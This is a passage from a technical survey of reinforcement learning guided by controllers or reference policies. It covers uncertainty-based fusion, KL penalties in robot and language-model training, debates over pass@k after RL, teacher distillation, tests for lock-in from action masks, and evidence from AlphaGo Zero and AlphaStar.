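| 1 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The learner is a group of ten policies, each with a different random initialization. Its variance is the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their means. For example, if half of the policies have a mean of 0.6 and the other half 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The policies' means tend to differ more in unfamiliar states, so the controller takes over where the learner has little experience.

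This can fail at the start of training because new networks often all output values close to zero, so their outputs are similar before they have learned anything. Rana and colleagues found that the policies became more varied after a few updates.

An earlier version, *Multiplicative Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2020), used a single policy during training. That policy's deviation reflected how much it explored, not how much it had learned, so the program reduced the controller's influence from 100% to zero on a fixed schedule. Without the schedule, the learner's performance soon levelled off near the controller's. The group of policies removes the need for a schedule, but the designer still has to choose the controller's deviation.

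### The controller's minimum deviation

A hand-written controller outputs a single number, so the program has to construct a deviation for it. Rana and colleagues add typical sensor noise to the state many times and measure how much the controller's output varies. This measures how sensitive the controller is to noise, but not how good its output is. A controller that always outputs 0.2 would have a deviation of zero, so the fused command would be 0.2 regardless of what the learner had found.

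To prevent this, the designer sets a minimum deviation. In the experiments, this minimum was usually larger than the measured deviation, so the designer's choice largely determined the controller's weight.

The minimum also determines how far the agent explores, because the fused deviation is never larger than the controller's. Suppose the learner in the example has a mean of 1.0 and a deviation of 1. If the controller's deviation is 0.2, the agent tries a command above 0.9 about once in 3,000 steps, compared with about once in nine steps if it is 0.5.

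On a navigation task with commands from −1 to 1, minimum deviations between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Low values gave the controller too much weight and values above 1 gave it too little, which caused the learning failures described in the previous section. The usable range may be quite different on other tasks, since it depends on the units of the command and the quality of the controller.

### Results in navigation and reaching

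The researchers compared the methods on two simulated tasks. In the navigation task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In the reaching task, an arm had to move its hand to a target while keeping its joints in positions from which it could easily move in any direction. The controller for this task moved the hand in a straight line and ignored the joint positions. The table shows the largest improvement over the controller, with ten training runs per method:

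| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Residual learning | 95% | 110% |
| Mixing based on the critic's error | 42% | Failed to learn |
| Fusion with a fixed schedule | 109% | 229% |
| Fusion by uncertainty | 116% | 282% |

The last row gives the score of the learned policy acting alone. The controller influenced which commands the agent tried in training, but it did not limit the final policy. Residual learning always needs the controller. Rana and colleagues suspect residual learning did worse at reaching because the controller was so far from optimal that corrections could not make the necessary changes. A hidden limit on the size of the correction could have this effect.

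In a separate test, they kept the controller after training and compared the fused policy with its two parts. The path score in the table is 1 if the robot always reaches the goal by the shortest route, and failed trips count as 0:

| Test | Controller alone | Learner alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation, familiar arenas (path score) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Simulated navigation, new arena (path score) | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
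| Real robot, cluttered lab | 274 seconds | Collision | 135 seconds |
| Real robot, narrow corridors | 277 seconds | Collision | 117 seconds |
| Real arm, reaching | 98.2% success | 78.6% success | 98.2% success |

Keeping the controller made no difference to the path score in familiar arenas, but it helped in new situations. The learner, trained only in simulation, sometimes reversed erratically in the real office. Where the ten policies disagreed, the fused robot mostly followed the controller, which was slow but avoided collisions. On the real arm, fusion matched the controller's success rate and scored a third higher on ease of movement.

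The 2020 version showed a similar pattern. In a new simulated arena, the learner alone had a path score of 0.61, the controller 0.67 and the fused policy 0.73. These results depend on the controller being safe in unfamiliar places.

### Confident disagreement

Averaging can also produce a command that neither the controller nor the learner would choose. Suppose a robot is heading towards an obstacle, and the controller would steer left with a command of −0.6 while the learner would steer right with 0.6. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the fused mean is 0 and the robot drives straight ahead. The fused standard deviation is only 0.07, so the result looks more certain than either original command. The fused variance doesn't depend on the distance between the two means, so it is just as small when the controller and learner disagree as when they agree.

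Fixed-weight mixing has the same problem if the learner trains as though it were acting alone. Residual learning can avoid this problem because the learner can discover that adding 1.2 to the controller's −0.6 takes the robot safely around the right-hand side, provided the limit on its corrections is at least 1.2.

In their 2020 paper, Rana and colleagues suggest giving the controller full control whenever it and the learned policy disagree completely. In a later paper, they suggest using a distribution with two peaks, so that the agent could choose left or right instead of the average of the two.

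## Penalising departures from the controller

Residual learning and mixing change the command that the agent executes. A KL penalty lets the learner choose every action, but lowers its training objective when its action probabilities differ from those of a reference policy. If the reference is the existing controller, the learner tends to stay close to it and departs only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

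### The objective and its solution

Let π₀ be the reference policy and β the weight of the penalty. The learner maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − β KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ))]

For a single decision, this is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The best policy turns out to be

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z. Putting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

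J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. In a task with several steps, the same formula holds in each state with the action value, minus all later penalties, in place of r(a).

Suppose the reference gives a probability of 0.9 to an action worth 0.8, 0.01 to one worth 1.0, and the remaining 0.09 to worthless actions:

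| β | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 1.0 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 90% | 1% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 94% | 1.3% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 62% | 38% | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.00 |

With a large β, the learner mostly drops the worthless actions. The better action becomes more likely than the familiar one only when exp(0.2/β) exceeds 0.9/0.01 = 90, so β must be below 0.044. This threshold scales with the rewards, so if all rewards are multiplied by 10, β must also be multiplied by 10 to get the same policy.

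If the reference gives the better action a probability of zero, the action stays at zero for every positive β, and the penalty works like a hard mask. If the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, the optimal policy would choose it 2.4% of the time at β = 0.02 and 99.8% at β = 0.01. To reach that optimum, the learner first has to try the action and find out what it is worth.

A designer can also update the reference. If the learner reaches π* and π* becomes the new reference, the next optimum contains another factor of exp(r(a)/β). Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, shows that m such updates are equivalent to dividing β by m + 1. In the example with β = 0.1, one update would raise the probability of the better action from 8% to 38%, and four would raise it above 99%. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated exact updates of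 this kind approach the highest possible reward, provided that the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Making a deterministic controller usable

If the controller picks a single action in each state, the designer has to give the other actions a small probability, because any departure would otherwise have an infinite penalty.

*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* does this for a simulated car on a highway. Two slow vehicles ahead block the car. To get past, it can drop back, change lanes behind one of them and then overtake, but the first steps reduce its reward and the benefit comes only later. A rule-based controller performs this manoeuvre reliably, though not very fast.

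The car has nine actions, which combine three accelerations with three steering angles. The reference gives the rule's action a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.0125. A learner that always follows the rule has a KL divergence from the reference of ln(1/0.9) = 0.11, and one that always takes the same other action has ln(1/0.0125) = 4.38. The penalty's weight started at 2, so the second learner's initial penalty was about 8.6 more per step than the first's. The reward for a step is at most about 1, and a crash subtracts 10.

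The researchers relaxed the penalty by setting its weight to 200 times the coefficient of the learner's entropy bonus. The usual tuning method lowers this coefficient while the policy's entropy is above a target. The target here was −1, and the entropy of a choice among nine actions can't fall below 0, so the penalty should keep shrinking.

The replay buffer also held 200 episodes driven by the rule, with a bonus of 2 added to the reward of each step. These supplied 60% of the training examples at first and none after 1,000 episodes. The test results were:

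| Method | Escaped the slow vehicles | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 100% | 24.70 | 0% |
| Learner alone | 0% | 21.32 | 0% |
| Learner with KL penalty | 0% | 26.77 | 0% |
| Learner with the rule's episodes | 100% | 36.68 | 5% |
| Learner with both | 100% | 44.92 | 0% |

The penalty alone failed, even though the rule it used as a reference escaped the slow vehicles every time. The researchers suggest that the penalty left the learner too little room to explore. This can't be the whole explanation, because a learner that copied the rule would have escaped too. The penalty may also have relaxed before the learner had experienced the higher rewards beyond the slow vehicles. The rule's episodes put those rewards in the buffer from the start.

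With both kinds of help, the learner earned much more reward than the rule, so it wasn't limited to the performance of its imperfect reference. But the rewards varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.62 for the combined method, and the tests covered only this one traffic situation.

### References that are overconfident in unfamiliar states

For a continuous command, the designer can turn the controller's output into a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the learner's distribution has mean μ and deviation σ, the divergence is

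KL(π‖π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

The earlier controller outputs 0.2 where the best command is 1.0. If the learner has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence is 8 when σ₀ is 0.2 but about 850 when σ₀ is 0.02. For a given command, the pull towards the controller is proportional to 1/σ₀², so the penalty can overwhelm the reward when σ₀ is very small.

This is a particular problem when the reference is a network trained to copy demonstrations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that such a network's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The penalty was therefore strongest in states where the network had no training data and its suggested actions were poor.

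One experiment isolated the effect of the variance by giving a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 to a reference whose mean command achieved 60% of the best performance. As the variance fell, the penalties and gradients grew enormously, and the learner's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller values caused numerical overflow.

In another test, a simulated hand had to open a door and was rewarded only for success. Every reference had the same mean command, which opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from ordinary networks or groups of networks, the learner's success rate never exceeded 20% and later fell. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data, the learner reached nearly 100%.

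A minimum variance isn't enough, because the reference has to be more uncertain in unfamiliar states than near the demonstrations. The unsuccessful references already had a minimum of about 0.01, which prevents overflow, but they still pulled the learner towards bad suggestions there. The Gaussian process provided the extra uncertainty with a moderate increase in training time. On Half-Cheetah, a round of training went from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 demonstration steps and to 47 with 15,000.

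The driving controller's probability of 0.9 has a similar weakness, because it is the same in every state. A designer who knows where a rule is unreliable can have the reference give the rule's action a lower probability there.

### The starting model as the reference

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the reference is usually the model before this training. Each token is an action, but the reward often depends only on the finished answer. Zhang's analysis uses the fact that the token penalties add up to a penalty on the whole answer. The formula for a single decision therefore applies, with each complete answer treated as one action.

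Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference is right with probability p. The optimum is then right with probability

p exp(1/β) / [p exp(1/β) + 1 − p]

If p is 1%, this is 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The optimum also keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. If the starting model's correct solutions use algebra nine times as often as geometry, the trained model's correct solutions would too. Without a penalty, all mixtures of correct solutions earn the same reward, so the learner can stop using geometry altogether.

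The penalty helps preserve this variety. It is also useful when the reward comes from a model trained to predict human preferences. That model is most reliable on text like its training examples, and a learner that moves too far from such text may find bad answers that the model scores highly.

Many recent runs on mathematics and programming nevertheless set β to zero. They use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code, so the policy is less likely to exploit a flawed preference model. Qu and colleagues use β = 0 in this setting, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty "to avoid constraining model learning".

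Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that a model has to become more confident in correct steps to answer reliably on the first attempt, but the penalty discourages confidence whether a step is right or wrong. For example, if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the learner raises it to 0.99, the divergence is about 0.46 whether or not the token is correct.

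Their alternative preserves the set of likely tokens instead of their exact probabilities. The learner is free to concentrate probability on a correct answer. After a wrong answer, the update also moves probability towards the reference's other leading tokens, usually from its top eight. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the top eight included the next token of a written solution 97% of the time, and the top token alone matched it 84% of the time. The method improved first-attempt accuracy by up to 6% over versions with a KL penalty, and recovered some of the variety that training without a penalty loses. But it is designed to keep the learner close to the reference's likely tokens, so it does little to find solutions outside them.

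### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

Setting β to zero removes the penalty for departing from the starting model, but the starting model still determines what the learner tries first. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a solution with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to appear. A solution with a probability of one in a million may therefore never appear during training.

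This limit is clearest in GRPO, the usual algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore provide no learning signal from the reward. The only signal left on those problems is the KL penalty, if there is one, and it can only pull the learner back towards the reference.

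Yue and colleagues tested whether trained models could solve problems that their starting models couldn't. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The models included versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

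A two-problem example shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

The trained model is three times as good on one attempt, but has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k when only the final answer counts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24, and the trained model for 23. The starting models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that this training makes existing solutions more likely and does not create new ones. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did raise results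 at every number of attempts.

Restoring the KL penalty with β = 0.001 gave a similar pass@1 to training without it, but a much lower pass@128. At the fully trained optimum that the formula describes, such a small penalty should barely limit accuracy and should preserve the variety of correct answers, but a finite run can lose rare solutions long before reaching that optimum.

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model. Both views now have some experimental support. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found losses, but argues that they hide real gains. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all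 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests.

Part of the gain on the problems with 256 failures could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of at least one success in the next 256 attempts without more training. A second set of attempts by the starting model would show how much of the gain is luck. Luck is less likely to explain an improvement in pass@256 over a whole test, because it would affect both models.

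The losses seem to come mainly from problems that the starting model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes them to training that commits to a wrong approach before the learner has sampled a rare correct one. Training can lose little on problems the starting model never solves, and easy problems yield many correct samples. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the starting model must overtake the trained one if the losses reach a sufficiently dense range of hard problems, but need not otherwise. On this account, the results of Yue and colleagues and of *ProRL* come from different conditions.

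Two papers from November 2026 try to predict which outcome will occur. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* studies a small artificial environment in which a model has to learn to switch actions after its own failures. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training strengthened the old habit, while above it the model learned the new action and also applied it under other rules.

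For example, if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a new solution, a run with 10,000 groups of eight attempts will have, on average, about eight groups with a success. If the chance is one in a million, the average is 0.08. The measure did not predict results reliably for lower learning rates or new model sizes, so there is no general threshold yet.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with artificial tasks that combine simpler skills. Reinforcement learning improved only models that already produced some complete solutions; mastering the separate skills wasn't enough. After the researchers taught the models to combine skills, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

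A more informative reward can also remove the need to find a complete solution by chance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that training with frequent, correct feedback could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. In the 99-square corridor, a reward for each step towards the lower exit would have a similar effect.

Cai and colleagues instead used a teacher to supply the successful examples that were missing. In each of three rounds, the model first trained on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points from the starting models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the view that the learner mainly lacked successful examples, but the new solutions came at least partly from the teacher.

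Sampling more attempts per problem can have diminishing or even negative returns. Lee and colleagues found that going from 32 attempts to 64 lowered average pass@1 from 48.7% to 45.1%. When they gave each attempt a short hint, such as the name of a theorem, eight attempts were enough to reach 48.9%.

Some claims in this dispute are much stronger than their evidence. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the starting model led at 64 attempts. The paper calls this result "decisive", but it compares only one pair of models on 30 problems, where a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

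The starting model's limit appears to be practical rather than absolute. The softmax gives every token some probability, so ordinary sampling could in principle produce any answer, but a correct one must appear often enough for the learner to reinforce it before training suppresses it. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, often on mathematics problems, so it is unclear where the limit lies in much larger training runs.

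### When imitation pulls the learner back down

The reference can also be a stronger model, called a teacher. In on-policy distillation, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's in the states the student visits. There is usually no reward term, so the student matches the teacher if training succeeds fully. A KL penalty with an extremely large β has the same result.

A student can outperform its teacher during training and then fall back towards the teacher's level. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on household tasks in a text-based environment. A Gemma student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8% and then fell to 73.7%, while its much larger teacher scored 68.9%. A Qwen student rose from 11.6% to 86.1% and then fell to 80.7%, while its teacher scored 80.0%. The peaks may be slightly too high because the researchers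 selected them using the test results.

They explain the rise and fall with a model of a task that requires two correct decisions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the student's probabilities of getting each one right, and q₁ and q₂ the teacher's. During imitation, each of the student's probabilities changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

where λᵢ is the learning speed for that decision. The last factor moves the student towards the teacher from either direction, even if the student was already better. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes near-certain decisions change slowly.

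In their example, the teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83² = 68.9% of attempts. The student starts out very good at the first decision and poor at the second, with learning speeds of 0.025 and 1:

| Stage | First decision | Second decision | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Peak | About 99% | About 83% | 82.0% |
| End | 83% | 83% | 68.9% |

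At the start, the second decision improves about 1,700 times as fast as the first gets worse. The student therefore learns what the teacher does better before it loses its own advantage. The imitation loss falls throughout, so it cannot be used to detect when performance begins to decline.

The proof that the student temporarily overtakes the teacher requires

λ₂q₂(1 − q₂) > λ₁q₁(1 − q₁)

which means that, near the teacher's level, the weak decision closes its gap faster than the strong one. The student must also start out better than the teacher at the first decision and worse at the second. If it starts out worse at both, it can't overtake the teacher in this model. Zhong and colleagues chose the learning speeds for illustration, so the model's close match with the Gemma student's peak is not evidence for it.

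The student's individual decisions provide better evidence. Near the Qwen student's peak, the successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured had an average probability of 0.36. Five updates later, this had fallen to 0.12, while the probability of teacher-supported actions had risen from 0.80 to 0.89. Most of the lost performance was on tasks that the teacher usually failed. At their peaks, both students solved 57.4% of these tasks, but by the end the Qwen student solved 30.9% and the Gemma student 38.8%.

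When the researchers protected successful actions from the teacher's contrary signal, final success rates rose to 91.0% for Qwen and 88.9% for Gemma. The students no longer lost their gains, which supports the researchers' explanation that imitation had caused the losses by suppressing those actions.

In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) prove that imitating even a stronger teacher can lower a student's reward. They also give an example in which adding a reinforcement-learning term to the imitation objective still doesn't guarantee improvement. One reason is that the teacher may choose a route that the student can't finish.

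Suppose the teacher takes such a route 95% of the time and usually succeeds, but the student would succeed only 20% of the time on that route and 50% on the alternative. With the teacher as the reference and β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives the alternative a probability of only 51%. At β = 0.05, the probability is 95%.

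## Testing whether the restriction hides better policies, and loosening it

A mask, a cap on corrections or a controller that never hands over can cause lock-in, where the restriction keeps the learner from trying or adopting a better policy. The training log's record of states, actions and rewards isn't enough to determine whether lock-in has occurred.

### Why the training log isn't enough

In the earlier three-square corridor, the upper exit gives a reward of 0 in the first version and 2 in the second. If a mask forbids moving up, the agent walks down and collects 1 in both versions, so the two logs are identical. From the top square, however, the mask does not reduce the best possible return in the first version, but reduces it by 60% in the second.

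The same is true of any mask. The probability of a log is a product that contains, for each step, the factor

π(a|s) × P(r, s′|s, a)

where P is the probability that the environment responds to action a with reward r and next state s′. The log contains only allowed actions. If two environments differ only in what forbidden actions do, every factor is the same in both, so any statistical check of the log raises an alarm equally often in both. A check that detects harmful masks 80% of the time would also raise a false alarm for 80% of the harmless ones.

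Researchers who evaluate new policies from old logs call this problem deficient support. Their standard method divides each reward by the old policy's probability of choosing the action, so rewards for an action it chose 10% of the time count tenfold. If that probability is zero, the log contains no rewards to reweight. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that existing learning algorithms can then fail catastrophically. One of its remedies limits the new policy to actions that appear in the log, which would leave a harmful mask in place.

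The log can still be informative near a mask's boundary. For example, the peak-load mask allowed a switch-off only if the forecast was at least 1.20. Forecasts of 1.19 and 1.21 describe almost the same situation, so switch-offs at 1.21 are good evidence about what a switch-off at 1.19 would do. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on this idea. The estimator can't help with a forecast of 0.90, because the log has no switch-offs at similar forecasts.

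### Counting contact with the limit

The easiest test is to count how often the trained learner's output is at the edge of the allowed range. In the warehouse example, the learner may order 65 to 105 boxes when the rule suggests 85. If orders come in steps of 5, there are nine possible sizes, and a random choice would be one of the two edges 22% of the time. A trained learner that orders exactly 65 boxes in 70% of these cases would probably order fewer if the range allowed it.

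For a residual policy, the count should use the average correction, without exploration noise. If the cap is 0.3, the average correction is 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 16% of the sampled corrections will exceed the cap even though the average is below it.

Reaching the limit often doesn't prove that the limit does harm, because the best action may happen to lie there. A limit can also do harm when the learner rarely reaches it. For example, the earlier robot's controller steers left around an obstacle with a command of −0.6. This may be the best way to pass on the left, while passing on the right with 0.6 would be faster. With corrections capped at 0.3, the best correction is then zero, so the learner never reaches the limit even though the faster route lies outside it.

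The test also doesn't work for actions without a natural order, such as the lanes in the paint shop, because their masks have no edge. The raw scores of the forbidden lanes can't replace the test, because the learner has never tried those lanes in that state.

### Widening the limit and retraining

If the learner often reaches the limit, the designer can widen it and train again. In the earlier example, the controller outputs 0.2 and the best command is 1.0. Raising the limit on corrections from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the highest possible command from 0.5 to 0.8. If the return improves, the old limit was too tight. If the return falls, the cause must be harder learning or chance, because the wider limit still allows every policy that the narrower one did.

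An unchanged return is less conclusive. In the obstacle example, the learner needs a correction of 1.2 to pass on the right, so caps of 0.6 and 0.9 would not improve the return.

Luck is a serious problem for any test that involves retraining. On Half-Cheetah, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) compares two groups of five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If someone had widened an action mask between the two groups, they could easily have attributed the difference to the mask.

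*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of training runs. With five runs per setting, a standard t-test reliably detects only differences of about twice the standard deviation across runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17. Testing each trained policy for more episodes doesn't replace extra runs, because the variation comes from training.

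### Training without the restriction

If training without the restriction produces a clearly better policy, the restricted learner was missing better options. Stappert and colleagues found this with their inventory masks when lost sales cost little. But if the unrestricted run fails, the mask may still be hiding a better policy. In their peak-load task, the unmasked agent missed even the policies that the masked agents found, so it could just as easily have missed a better one that the mask ruled out.

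A fairer test is to start from the restricted policy and continue training without the restriction. The learner can already reach the reward, so it only has to find improvements. However, it still explores mostly around its old behaviour, and its probabilities for the formerly forbidden actions are arbitrary. The return may drop at first, so the designer has to allow time for it to recover.

### Forcing forbidden actions

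The most direct test is to make the agent take forbidden actions. This is usually only acceptable in a simulator, which must be able to return to a saved state:

1. Run the restricted policy and save some of the states it visits most often.
2. From a saved state, run many episodes in which the policy makes every choice.
3. From the same state, run equally many episodes in which the program forces one forbidden action and the policy makes every later choice.
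4. Compare the average returns.

The number of episodes depends on the gain d that the designer wants to detect and on the standard deviation σ of the returns. With n episodes in each arm of the test, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5% significance level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) gives

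n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/d²

Detecting a gain of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1 takes 15.68/0.04 = 392 episodes per arm, or 784 in total. Detecting a gain of 0.1 would take four times as many.

The designer can run fewer episodes if the log already gives a precise average return for the restricted policy from that state. Only the forced arm is then needed, and 196 episodes are enough. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach to one-step decisions, using logged data for the actions it covers and new trials only for the others. The designer can also use the same random events in both arms. If the paired returns then have a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs are enough.

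Testing many actions requires more episodes. Testing 20 harmless bans at the 5% level each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by 20 fixes this but raises the number of episodes needed to about 750 per arm.

Forcing a single action can also mislead if that action helps only when the agent acts differently afterwards too. In the corridor where the upper exit gives 2, moving up from the middle square is worth 1.8 if the agent keeps going up. But if the program forces one move up and the always-down policy then takes over again, the agent turns round and gets 0.73. That is less than the 0.9 it would have got without the forced move, so the test would wrongly support the mask.

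Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that a policy that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds air units and uses them naively. To benefit from air units, it has to follow a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps. One remedy is to train a copy of the learner from the state after the forced action, so that its later choices can adapt.

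The same issue arises when a teacher suggests actions to a student. Sabbaghi and colleagues weight each suggestion by how much it raises the reward when the student has to finish the task on its own, so the same suggestion can help one student and harm another. They estimate these effects from the student's ordinary attempts, without extra episodes. But the estimate only works if the student gives some probability to every action the teacher might choose, so it can't assess an action that a mask forbids.

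A clear gain from a forced action is more conclusive than no gain. If forcing an action in some state raises the return, a policy that always takes that action there is better than the current one, at least in the simulator. Before concluding that the mask limits the return, the designer should also force the allowed alternatives, because the learner may have overlooked one that is just as good.

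### Evidence from Go and StarCraft II

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of a learner that did better without human examples. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. After 40 days of training it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player. A chart by DeepMind (2017) puts Master at about 4,800 on the Elo scale and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

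The results show that a learner could find better policies than those of human experts without using human games. They don't show that human games had prevented earlier versions from finding such policies, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different training method and relied entirely on its neural networks to evaluate positions. Its developers credited much of its strength to an algorithmic change. The earlier versions were also free to move away from the human games, which were a starting point rather than a mask.

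Go is also unusually well suited to learning without help. A program can simulate it exactly, and every self-play game has a winner, so even random play produces rewards. AlphaGo Zero played roughly 5 million games against itself before it beat AlphaGo, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extends the approach to chess and shogi, which have the same advantages.

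In StarCraft II, the agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a game lasts for thousands of steps. Vinyals and colleagues started their program, AlphaStar, from a network trained to imitate human players. During reinforcement learning, they penalised differences between its action probabilities and that network's. They also sampled strategies from human games, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and sometimes rewarded the agent for following them. They measured the effect of each step in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up:

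| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "very easy" opponent has 418. The agent without human data would therefore lose to the very easy opponent more than 80% of the time.

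Reinforcement learning improved on imitation by 464 points with the penalty, but by only 84 without it. Vinyals and colleagues explain that human data keep many relevant styles of play in use throughout training. The penalty therefore seems to have helped the learner explore. It didn't hold the learner at the level of its reference, since the full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players and the imitation network ranked above 84%.

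However, the rating of 149 comes from an unrestricted run that failed. With this algorithm and amount of training, the agent couldn't find good strategies without human data. That doesn't mean the best strategies resemble human ones.

### Loosening on a fixed schedule

A designer who wants help only at the start of training can loosen the restriction on a fixed schedule. For example, the program could shrink a penalty by 1% after every update, or widen the warehouse band by five boxes every 10,000 steps. A fixed schedule is simple, but the right speed varies between tasks.

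Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, studied this with language models that do household tasks in a text-based environment or shop on a simulated website. The teacher was a copy of the student that had learned to use written hints, which the student never saw. The student trained on a mixture of reward and imitation. It became more like the teacher at first, but stopped getting closer somewhere between step 50 and step 90, depending on the model and the task, so no single schedule would suit them all. In one comparison, reducing the teacher's influence linearly gave fluctuating results and a lower final success rate than a rule that responded to the student's progress.

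No constant imitation weight was ideal throughout training either. Ten times the usual weight gave the fastest early progress but a lower final success rate, while a tenth of the usual weight made early progress much slower.

### Releasing at a threshold

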